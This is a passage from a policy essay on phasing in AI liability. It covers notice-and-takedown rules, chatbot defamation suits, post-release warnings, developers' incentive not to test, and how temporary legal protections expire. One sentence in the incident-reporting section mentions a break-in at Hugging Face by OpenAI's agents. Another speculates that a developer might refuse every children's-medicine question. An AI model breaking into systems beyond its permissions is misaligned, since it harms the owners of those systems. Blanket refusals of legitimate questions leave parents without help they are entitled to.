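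An AI fund would also have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If six developers had to provide the $15 billion now spread across 95 reactors, each would owe $2.5 billion, and one bankruptcy would remove a sixth of the fund. The largest AI companies could afford that more easily than a small utility could, but a start-up could not afford it. The law would also need some way to divide the bill. Charging the same amount for each model, as if models were reactors, would ignore that one may have a thousand users and another a billion. Shares based on revenue would be simple to calculate but would undercharge a small company with a dangerous model.

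Removing a cap depends heavily on whether insurers can measure the risk. Airline crashes happened often enough for insurers to learn what they cost, which probably made it easier for airlines to accept unlimited liability in the 1990s. Nuclear insurers still have almost no severe accidents to study. AI poses both kinds of risk. Wrong doses and bad legal advice could produce enough claims for insurers to set prices, if people can bring them. A power grid failure caused by an AI system would be more like a nuclear meltdown, with few past cases to study. The case for a cap or a pool is therefore much stronger for extreme losses than for injuries like the girl's. A single cap for all AI harm would also shield developers from the more common claims, for which they need the least protection.

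Contracts made the airline cap unusually easy to raise. Every passenger's ticket was a contract with the airline, so airlines could offer better terms in 1966 and again in the 1990s without changing the treaty. Passengers who saw the notice could also buy their own insurance. People who live near a reactor have no such contract, and neither does the girl. A legislature that capped AI liability would need to write increases into the statute from the start, as the Montreal Convention does, because the people affected could not obtain them by contract.

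Open-weight models fit neither system well. Airlines and reactor owners run the dangerous equipment and need government permission to keep operating, so a regulator can make them pay after an accident. A developer that has published its model's weights may earn nothing from the clinics that run copies, and it may have closed by the time someone is hurt. The clinics could pay instead, but thousands of small users would be much harder to identify and bill than the owners of 95 reactors. A pool for these models would have to collect money before release, when the developer still exists but nobody knows how many copies there will be.

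## What changes when liability begins with notice?

A developer with a notice-based duty becomes liable for a harm only after it learns of the problem. Until then, it has no duty to search for defects. Once a victim, customer or regulator reports the problem, the developer must act within a reasonable time or be liable for the harm that follows.

In the fever-medicine example, the developer's staff read reports of wrong doses in April 2028 and did not change the model. Under a notice rule, the developer would owe nothing to the boy whom the model harmed in August 2027. It would probably owe damages to the girl, who took the overdose in May 2028, unless a month was too little time to correct the model.

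Unlike a liability cap that rises every few years, a notice rule does not reduce developers' protection over time. It applies separately to each defect, so a developer with twenty years' experience could still owe nothing for a failure that nobody had reported. Cure periods, which let a firm correct a violation before an agency fines it, apply the same idea to regulation.

From the 1990s, lawmakers around the world based the liability of digital services on notice (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*). A service could become liable once it knew of illegal material, but not for failing to anticipate it. Many people thought treating internet companies as the publishers of their users' posts would hold back new products.

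### Rules for online platforms

Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects companies that host users' files from damages when those users infringe copyright. A copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy, and the host must remove the copy quickly. The user can object with a counter-notice, and the host may then restore the material after a ten-day wait. The host must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances.

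A host does not have to monitor its service, but it can lose its protection without receiving a notice. This happens if the host knows of infringement, or of facts that make infringement apparent, and leaves the material up, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026). Courts have required knowledge of specific infringing material. Otherwise a host that was vaguely aware of piracy would have to go looking for it.

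For most other claims, American law has no notice rule. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone used the online service AOL to advertise T-shirts that joked about the attack, and listed Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and, at one point, an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, but similar posts kept appearing.

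In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act barred Kenneth Zeran's suit over defamatory posts on AOL. Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Zeran argued that AOL was more like a bookshop, which can be liable once it knows that a book is defamatory. The judges rejected the distinction, partly for practical reasons. They reasoned that a service that faced a possible lawsuit after every complaint would find it easier to delete posts than to investigate them. A service that screened its own pages would also learn of more defamatory posts and so face more suits.

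The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 keeps notice-based liability but adds safeguards. Under Article 6, a host loses its exemption if it knows of illegal content and does not act quickly. For damages claims, knowing facts that make the illegality apparent is enough. Article 16 requires hosts to provide an electronic way to report content. A report counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its exemption merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content in good faith. If a host loses the exemption, other EU or national law determines whether it is liable.

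Legislators wrote these rules for material that users supply. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer probably cannot rely on Section 230 or Article 6 for most of those answers. The rules are more useful as models for a new AI statute.

### How many notices are wrong?

The copyright system offers the best evidence on whether people send accurate notices. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them about Google's web search, and legal researchers reviewed it by hand. Nearly 30 per cent of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In one request in 25, the material that the sender wanted removed did not match the work it had supposedly copied, which implies about 4.5 million fundamentally flawed requests across the whole set.

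All the requests in that sample appeared to come from automated systems, but people made mistakes too. Among requests about Google's image search, 70 per cent raised serious questions. One person had sent 53 per cent of all the image-search requests, and the researchers thought all of these were probably invalid. This implies that a little over a third of the remaining requests were questionable. Neither sample contained any use of the counter-notice procedure, which hosts described as impractical.

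A post on a University of Akron blog dismissed the study as "incomplete data in support of dubious policy recommendations". Google partly funded the research, though the researchers say that neither of their funders directed the work. The "questionable" category is broad and includes requests that raised a possible fair use defence, on which reasonable lawyers could disagree. The figure of one in 25 is better evidence of plain error. Urban and colleagues conclude that the system's basic features work well and give copyright owners a cheaper alternative to lawsuits.

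An AI developer that received millions of automated reports would probably automate its responses too. The easiest safe response to complaints about children's doses might be to refuse every question about children's medicine, including a parent's question about whether a dose was dangerous. A statute could discourage careless reports by penalising people who send false ones. Urban and colleagues suggest making copyright owners declare, under penalty of perjury, that their claims are accurate. This threat would be less suitable for a frightened parent who reports a chatbot's advice and turns out to be wrong.

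### Knowledge alone after *Cox*

If a company would not otherwise be liable, a safe harbour gives it no reason to answer notices. In March 2026, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* removed much of the threat of liability for internet access providers.

In 2013 and 2014, record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about accounts allegedly sharing music illegally. Ochoa reports that Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A court had already ruled that Cox was ineligible for the safe harbour because it had not reasonably carried out a policy against repeat infringers. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

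The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some subscribers were infringing and continuing to serve them is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable, but objected that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", as Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports. In her view, the decision made the safe harbour obsolete because access providers no longer faced a realistic risk of liability, whatever they knew.

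Ochoa faults the majority for applying a principle from an old case about video recorders. A recorder's manufacturer had no involvement with its customers after the sale, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could end it. Similarly, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers is closer to Cox, while one that publishes the weights is closer to the manufacturer.

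In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann expects the decision to come up in disputes about AI systems that go wrong without anyone intending it. The decision should matter little in an injury case like the girl's, because it interprets copyright law and negligence does not require intent. But before a legislature offers AI developers protection from liability in exchange for acting on reports, it should check that they would be liable without that protection.

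### A filter for false statements

*Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a 2023 post by the law professor Eugene Volokh on The Volokh Conspiracy, proposes a notice rule for chatbots that defame people. In his example, a chatbot invented a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R., along with quotations attributed to real publications. The company is very unlikely to have known in advance that its model would produce these claims, but once R.R. complains, an employee can search for the quotations and find that they do not exist.

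The company could then add the false claim to a table and use software to check the model's answers against that table before users see them. Volokh calls this "notice-and-blocking". If the company instead lets the model repeat the claim, it does so knowingly or recklessly. American defamation law calls this "actual malice", and even a public official can win a case by proving it.

In *Large Libel Models*, Volokh (2023) would not make a company investigate genuine disputes, such as when a model accurately reports a credible newspaper's accusation and the subject denies it. He accepts that a filter would miss some rewordings and block some innocent sentences, but he thinks a company whose model does well on the bar exam should have to prove that it cannot build a reasonable filter. He also acknowledges, as a drawback of allowing AI libel suits in general, that judges and juries without technical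 training may have to decide which designs are feasible.

*The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* (Volokh, 2021) found that courts had not settled, even for human authors, whether a writer who learns that their online article is libellous must correct or remove it.

*Walters v. OpenAI* did not test his proposal. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzlement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had defamed someone. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises:

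- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings. The journalist himself established within about an hour and a half that it was untrue.
- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice.
- He admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He could not recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires.

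Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make mistakes. The judge replied that holding OpenAI liable on that basis would amount to strict liability. Knowing that a model makes things up therefore did not count as notice of any particular false statement. Someone who complained about a false statement and was then harmed when the model repeated it would have a much stronger case.

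Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, made that kind of claim against Meta in 2025. He said he told the company in August 2024 that its chatbot was falsely linking him to the attack on the US Capitol. According to his complaint, Meta later stopped the chatbot from answering written questions about him, but its voice feature still repeated the accusation. Meta settled in August 2025. Starbuck sued Google that October over other false accusations, again alleging that he had complained repeatedly. Google replied that most of the claims concerned errors by Bard, an older chatbot, and that it had worked to reduce those errors.

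Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after an AI summary in Google's search results contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of it. If it can prove those losses, it avoids one of the problems that defeated Walters, but under a pure notice rule it could not recover for contracts it lost before anyone told Google about the error.

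Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"* quotes a review in which Goldberg, a tort scholar, largely agrees with Volokh that chatbot companies are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, proposed narrowing this exposure. Under its proposal, a model's provider would count as the source of a defamatory statement the model made up, for the purposes of Section 230, only if several conditions were met. These include actual harm and the provider's failure to correct the statement within a reasonable time after notice, given the scale of the service and what is technically feasible.

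### Why a model is harder to correct than a post

A host can locate a post by its address and delete it without changing the rest of the site, but a model usually has no equivalent file to delete. It composes each answer from patterns in its weights, so it can repeat a false claim in different words or in response to a different question. A filter hides the claim without removing whatever made the model produce it. Retraining might remove the cause, but Kretschmer and colleagues note that retraining a large model is expensive and may cost a company more than it gains. They still favour liability because it would require companies to know what data they used and how to retrain a system that breaks the law.

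Volokh's filter works best for a false statement about a named person, since software can look for the name and the accusation together. A wrong dose is harder to recognise. The same number of millilitres might be safe for a ten-year-old and dangerous for a toddler, and the safe amount also depends on the strength of the medicine. To catch the error, the developer would need software that could check the dose against the whole conversation, or would have to block a wide range of useful answers.

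A legislature would also have to decide how much each report covers. If the first report covered only the exact answer that harmed the boy, the developer could block that answer and owe the girl nothing. If it covered every wrong dose for every child, one report could make the developer liable for errors it did not yet know how to prevent. A sensible compromise would be for the report to cover whatever a competent developer would have tested after reading it.

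Reports may also go to the wrong company. The girl's father would probably complain to the clinic, because he may not know whose model it uses. Unless the statute required the clinic to forward his complaint, the developer could truthfully say it had received no notice.

Open-weight models are the hardest to correct. In late 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for developers, after US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Google had no control over copies that people had already downloaded, so for such models a duty to publish a warning or a corrected version might help more than a duty to block.

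### Warnings after release

American product law already has a duty to warn that can arise after a sale, though not every state accepts it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, would require a seller to warn customers about a danger it discovers later if a reasonable seller would do so. A court would consider whether the seller knew or should have known of a substantial risk, whether it could identify and reach people who were unaware of the risk, whether they could act on the warning, and whether the risk was serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

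A developer that hosts its own model would struggle to argue that a warning was impractical, because it has a contract with the clinic and can reach it within minutes. But the warning would protect the girl only if the clinic acted on it. The developer can often correct a hosted model without waiting for the clinic, so a family could reasonably argue that a warning alone was not enough.

A drug case that Ramakrishnan cites supports that argument. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum that runs from a warning, to a stronger warning if the known risk justifies one, to withdrawing a product that the company knows or should know is too dangerous to use. For the developer, the steps might be an email to clinics, a block on dosing advice for children and, if neither worked, withdrawal of the model. Other courts are more reluctant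 to require a recall that no regulator has ordered.

### When the danger is a user

Sometimes a developer learns that a user, not the model, is dangerous. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after detecting violent content. It had considered contacting the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt people. Victims' families have sued, alleging that OpenAI knew enough to raise the alarm.

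In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. It would find that defence harder to use in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where the dispute is over what the company should have done with information it already had. American courts generally do not require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but they make exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient threatens. A developer would reply that it is not a therapist, that it has millions of users and that the conversations may not have identified a victim.

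A broad duty to report could also cause many false alarms. Suppose a developer flags 10,000 users a year for violent conversations and five of them later attack someone. If it reported all 10,000, the police would receive 1,999 reports about harmless people for each report about a future attacker. Many of those people would be writing fiction or describing their fears. If the developer instead became liable only for conversations that its staff had read, it would have a reason to read fewer.

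### The incentive not to look

The *Zeran* judges saw this problem in 1997, and Ramakrishnan considers it one of the main weaknesses of AI liability. A developer that tests its model may create evidence that the model causes harm. Its records may also show that it knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals also have a reason not to look for harms, but regulators can order them to test or disclose. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face much less regulatory pressure to do so.

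A notice rule strengthens the temptation not to investigate, because the developer's liability depends on what it knows. Suppose a $2 million study before release would reveal the wrong doses, and correcting them would cost $20 million at any time. Without the study, the model would cause $30 million of harm before the first report arrived, and the developer would then correct the doses immediately.

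| When the developer is liable | Its costs with the study | Its costs without the study |
|---|---|---|
| Only after it actually knows | $22 million | $20 million |
| Once it should have known | $22 million | $50 million |
| For all harm from the defect | $22 million | $50 million |

Under the first rule, the developer saves $2 million by skipping the study, and patients suffer $30 million of harm. The second rule is the "should have known" standard from *Feldman*, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. This rule makes the study worthwhile even if victims have only a one-in-ten chance of proving their case, because the developer would then expect to pay $3 million in damages for skipping it.

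The study might also leave records that cost the developer money in other lawsuits. If the expected cost of those records were $5 million, the study would cost $7 million in total, and a one-in-ten chance of paying $30 million would no longer justify it. Constructive knowledge therefore reduces Ramakrishnan's problem but does not eliminate it. Constructive knowledge also removes much of the protection that a notice rule gives developers. If a developer should have found the wrong doses before release, it is liable to the boy as well as the girl, much as it would be under ordinary negligence.

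A narrower option is to treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In a patent case that Ochoa discusses, the Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The rule would apply to a developer that cancelled a test because it expected bad results, but not to one that had never thought of testing children's doses.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would be a partial solution at best, although it looks as effective as constructive knowledge in the table. Evidence of fault could still lead to punitive damages. Strict liability could also give developers more reason to avoid leaving evidence of what caused an injury. For example, a developer might publish its model's weights because victims of a cyberattack would then struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a court could count the choice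 of a riskier release against the developer.

A legislature could instead increase the penalties for failing to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that loses a lawsuit after failing to investigate and disclose the incident, or to hire independent investigators. Directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators. He doubts that such penalties would be enough, which is one reason he wants compulsory investigation as well as outside checks. If a testing rule covered children's medicine, the developer could no longer save $2 million by skipping the study, but it could still avoid looking for problems that the rule's drafters had not anticipated.

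The law could also protect companies that report problems. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI research organisation GovAI, recommends a pilot safe harbour for early, candid reports. It would combine this with mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of serious incidents. California officials said even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

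American evidence law already offers some protection of this kind. In a damages suit over an air crash, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, though lawyers can still use facts that its investigators gathered. Federal courts also generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company had been negligent. An AI statute could similarly keep a developer's report of a defect out of evidence while still letting people sue over the defect. If the statute also barred those suits, the developer could report the wrong doses in April, leave the model unchanged and not be liable to the girl in May.

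## Do temporary protections end on time?

Some temporary protections have ended on the date the law set, while others have lasted many years past it. A firm deciding whether to prepare for full liability has to guess which kind it has. In the earlier four-year example, a developer would not pay to clean its training data if it thought the chance of the legislature abandoning its timetable was more than one in seven.

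Examples from privacy, insurance, spaceflight, taxation and AI suggest why some expiry dates hold better than others. The examples are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to calculate how often lawmakers extend a protection.

### Cure periods in state privacy laws

California, Colorado and Connecticut each gave businesses a right to correct privacy violations before the state could take action, and each right ended on schedule.

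| State | Time to cure | Privacy law took effect | Right to cure ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30 days | January 2020 | 1 January 2023 |
| Colorado | 60 days | July 2023 | 1 January 2025 |
| Connecticut | 60 days | July 2023 | 1 January 2025 |

Colorado and Connecticut wrote an end date for the right to cure into their original statutes. California's statute had no end date, but in November 2020 voters approved a ballot measure that removed the right for state enforcement. Businesses there still get 30 days to cure before a consumer can sue for fixed statutory damages over a data breach.

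Connecticut's legislature told the attorney general to count the notices sent and the violations cured. The Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024) counted more than a dozen notices in the first six months, ten of them about privacy policies, but did not say how many violations were cured. Many companies had acted promptly, but some fixes were incomplete and every case needed further work. The office's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) put the running total at "dozens" of notices, including more than two dozen about privacy notices. Nearly all the companies in that group had taken steps to comply, though that does not mean they had fully complied.

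TicketNetwork was one company that did not comply in time. Connecticut wrote to it in November 2023 about an almost unreadable privacy notice with broken request links. TicketNetwork had 60 days to fix these problems but took until December 2024. It paid $85,000 in the state's first settlement under the law, according to the Connecticut Office of the Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026).

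These reports suggest that most companies respond once they receive a notice. But among companies that had never received one, the office kept finding privacy notices that nobody had updated for years. Some of those businesses may have been waiting for a letter before acting, though others may not have known about the law.

Ending the cure right did not disrupt anything, which probably made the date easier to keep. The rest of Connecticut's privacy law was already in force, and the attorney general had hired two more lawyers to enforce it. The attorney general can also still give a company time to fix a violation, but no longer has to.

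Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, the attorney general must give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before suing. This cure period has no expiry date, so firms keep the protection unless the legislature changes the law. In Connecticut, the legislature would have had to pass a new law to preserve the protection.

A cure period also suits some violations better than others. A company can rewrite a privacy notice, but the developer in the fever-medicine example can't undo the girl's liver damage. Connecticut allowed a cure only where the attorney general thought one was possible. A similar limit in an AI statute would let a developer supply missing documentation without excusing the first injury it causes.

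### Terrorism insurance shrank but did not end

Insurers paid out about $60 billion in today's money after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then largely stopped offering cover for terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government reimburses part of insurers' losses after a major attack. The programme protects insurers from large payouts, not defendants from lawsuits, but it is a useful example because Congress reduced the protection in steps.

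Congress intended the programme to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built up capacity. It has since renewed the programme in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and the current term ends in December 2027. The insurers' own share grew over much of that time:

| Year | Deductible each insurer pays first, as a share of its premiums | Government's share of losses above the deductible | Total industry losses needed before the government pays |
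|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7% | 90% | $5 million |
| 2005 | 15% | 90% | $5 million |
| 2007 | 20% | 85% | $100 million |
| 2016 | 20% | 84% | $120 million |
| 2018 | 20% | 82% | $160 million |
| 2020 onwards | 20% | 80% | $200 million |

Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in premiums on the eligible types of insurance and loses $500 million in an attack. In 2003 it would have paid the first $70 million and a tenth of the rest, or $113 million in all. Under the terms in place since 2020, it would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the rest, or $260 million. The Treasury can later recover some of its payments through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies.

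The steps that Congress wrote into each law took effect on time. The 2015 renewal, for example, reduced the government's share by one percentage point a year until 2020 without further votes. Insurers told GAO, Congress's audit agency, that they considered the effect of the changes at each renewal and adjusted their risk management where necessary. This is some evidence that firms prepare for a shrinking protection when the steps are small and already law.

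Ending the US terrorism insurance programme has been much harder. It lapsed once, for 12 days, before Congress renewed it in January 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) finds little apparent success in developing a long-term private replacement, even though terrorism insurance became widely available and the industry's financial capacity grew greatly. The government has never had to pay a claim, and insurers pay nothing in advance for its backing. The Treasury estimates that insurers collected $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2023.

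The insurers' share has also stopped growing. The 2019 renewal left it essentially unchanged, and on 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed another renewal, to December 2034, that would do much the same (InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026)). The vote was 373 to 15, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*, and in July the bill was waiting for the Senate. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes a proposed committee amendment that would instead have shortened the extension to five years and raised the industry-wide threshold to $250 million.

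### The spaceflight learning period

In 2004, Congress restricted the safety rules that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could write for people aboard commercial spacecraft. It called this restriction a learning period and gave it eight years. The notes to the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* record eight extensions:

| Law enacted | New date for the end of the learning period |
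|---|---|
| December 2004 | 23 December 2012 (the original date) |
| February 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| September 2015 | 1 April 2016 |
| November 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| September 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| December 2023 | 9 March 2024 |
| March 2024 | 11 May 2024 |
| May 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

The learning period limits regulation, not tort suits. Passengers and their families may still find it hard to sue because the FAA must require launch companies and passengers to waive claims against each other. The FAA can still make rules to protect people on the ground. It can also restrict a design or practice that has seriously injured someone on board or created a high risk of doing so. It made no new rule after a crew member died in a Virgin Galactic test flight in 2014, and the accident investigators did not recommend one.

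By 2023 the FAA thought that it and the industry were ready for regulation. The RAND Corporation, in an independent assessment ordered by Congress, recommended letting the learning period expire. The companies that flew people to space unanimously wanted to keep it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). An industry advisory committee said the industry would not be ready until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". Karina Drees of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade group, warned in Axios' *Private human spaceflight regulation is up in the air* (2023) that regulations could freeze development before the industry matured, which would harm safety in the long run.

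Drees's argument has some merit, because a rule written around one design can discourage a safer one. But the learning period was also supposed to give companies time to agree on their own safety standards, and RAND did not find that it had helped them do so. The FAA suggested that the lack of regulation may have slowed this work, because companies had no official performance requirements for their standards to meet.

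In May 2024, the restriction on passenger safety rules lapsed for five days before Congress extended it again. A gap that short is of little use to a regulator. The FAA had estimated in 2023 that a final rule would take about five years from the start of its consultation with industry. By contrast, a court can apply an existing negligence rule to an accident on the first day after a liability shield ends.

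### A tax break that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred American states from taxing internet access or imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. Congress set the ban to last three years, but renewed it in 2001, 2004 and 2007, added several short extensions from 2014, and made it permanent in February 2016. The ban had lapsed for more than a year before the 2004 renewal, which Congress made retroactive.

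States that already taxed internet access in 1998 could continue at first. A 2016 law made the internet industry's temporary protection from such taxes permanent and gave the states still collecting them until 30 June 2020 to stop. The states' exception ended on time.

This was a tax law, and internet access providers did not injure anyone by paying less tax. An AI liability shield would leave identifiable people with medical bills, so it might attract more opposition at renewal. Still, internet access was an established business by 2016, so the history gives developers a reason to doubt that a "temporary" shield will end merely because the industry has matured.

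### Colorado rewrites its AI law

A legislature can also extend a protection by postponing the duties that would replace it. Colorado did this with its AI Act of May 2024, one of the first broad AI statutes in the United States. The Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Deployers also had to assess their systems' effects every year.

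Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the Act in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April 2026. LawFuel reports that this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request.

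On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the Colorado AI Act was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Byte Back (2026) describes the new law as far narrower and as a response to complaints that the original was too broad, burdensome for businesses and uncertain. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law covers decisions made from that date, although xAI's lawsuit could delay it again.

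Besides changing the date, Colorado's rewrite of its AI Act dropped the duty of care and the annual assessments but kept disclosure and record-keeping duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Colorado's new law also changed how developers and deployers share liability. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the original law imposed joint and several liability, under which one firm may have to pay the whole sum, while the new law divides liability by fault. A developer can now be liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. If an employer used a general-purpose model to reject job applicants and the developer hadn't offered it for hiring, the developer would probably not be liable under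 this law.

A company that spent 2025 preparing yearly assessments therefore did work that the new law does not require, while one that waited saved the money. The preparation may still have some value, because Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), expects businesses to use AI governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care. But a Colorado firm has good reason to wait and see whether its next AI deadline holds. The European Union has also postponed dates in its AI Act.

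### Who gains from delay

A delay usually benefits a few firms that know what they stand to gain. Only three American companies can launch people into space, and each can easily track a bill that would affect its passengers. The people who might benefit from a safety rule are mostly those who have not yet bought a ticket.

AI liability would have the same imbalance. Suppose that delaying a liability date by a year would save six developers $10 million each and cost 100,000 families an average of $1,000. The families would lose $100 million in total, while the developers would save $60 million. But each developer would readily pay for a lobbyist, while few families would know they were going to be hurt. Organised groups that expect to pay for the harm, such as health insurers or deployers, could oppose the delay more effectively than the families could.

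Firms that have already prepared can also lose from a delay, because their competitors avoid the same expense for longer. But they may not fight for the original date if the delay reduces their own costs too.

Legislators can most easily extend a protection by adding the extension to a bill they expect to pass anyway. SpaceNews reports that the annual defence bill included the December 2024 extension of the learning period and three more years of government cover for large launch accidents. A legislator who opposed either one would have had to get it removed from the bill or vote against military funding. A legislature that wanted an AI shield to end on time could require a separate vote on any extension, but a later legislature could repeal that requirement.

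### What should end a stage?

A calendar date is the easiest trigger to apply because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived, and developers can plan for it. But legislators have to guess how fast AI will change when setting the date, which later gives firms a plausible reason to ask for more time.

A review can consider new evidence, but it may have no effect unless the law attaches a consequence to it. For spaceflight, Congress ordered progress reports every 30 months, a set of readiness indicators, two transition plans and the independent assessment, but none of these could end the learning period. The Montreal Convention's reviews have more force because they raise airlines' liability with inflation unless most member states object. An AI statute could similarly raise developers' liability cap after each review unless the legislature voted to stop it.

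Legislators might instead begin full liability once an insurance market exists, for example when three insurers offer developers $10 million of cover. This would answer the objection that firms can't insure against the new risk. But while developers have little liability, they have little reason to buy cover and insurers have little reason to sell it, so the condition might never be met. The terrorism programme has a related problem. Private insurers offer cover, but most of it qualifies for federal support, and the Congressional Research Service is unsure whether cover would remain available and affordable without that support.

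Basing liability on a measured capability could link it more directly to danger. For example, a developer might become strictly liable for break-ins once its model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. The law would then have to specify the test, the passing score and who runs it. RAND made a similar criticism of the FAA, which had not precisely defined its readiness indicators or set targets for them. A developer that ran its own tests would also have a reason to choose easy ones or avoid testing, as it would under a notice rule.

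The choice of trigger also affects developers' incentives. If liability for wrong doses began once a model answered 95 per cent of dosing questions correctly, a developer at 94 per cent would have a reason not to improve. A trigger based on dangerous abilities avoids rewarding inaccuracy, but it could encourage a developer to hide those abilities. An outside tester would reduce both problems.

The federal indemnity for nuclear power shrank automatically as regulators licensed more reactors, which were easy to count and hard to hide. AI has no equally good measure, since neither the number of models nor a developer's revenue reliably indicates danger.

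### Making expiry more likely

Most of these protections were set to expire unless legislators acted. The cure periods in Colorado and Connecticut ended on schedule, but legislators extended the protections for spaceflight and terrorism insurance. A protection is more likely to end on time if the next rule is ready before it expires. For AI, this would mean writing the later liability standard into the original statute and deciding in advance which injuries it covers, so that courts could apply it as soon as the protection ends.

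Smaller steps may also help. If a cap on damages rose from $500,000 to $5 million overnight, developers would have a strong reason to fight the change. If it rose by $750,000 a year for six years, they would have less reason to fight each step, and if legislators later cancelled the last three, the cap would still have reached $2.75 million. The terrorism programme's annual steps worked this way, although insurers accepted them as part of a renewal they wanted.

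A legislature could also combine a condition with a final date. For example, strict liability might begin when enough insurers offer cover or on 1 January 2032, whichever comes first. The condition would allow an earlier start if the insurance market developed quickly, and the date would end developers' protection even if the market never developed.

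## How does the European Union stage liability for AI?

The European Union (EU) is changing its liability law for AI in a single step. From 9 December 2026, people injured by newly released software can sue its maker under a revised Product Liability Directive. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a two-stage AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025. The AI Act's timetable runs from February 2025 to August 2030, but it covers regulation rather than compensation.

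### A new product liability law from 9 December

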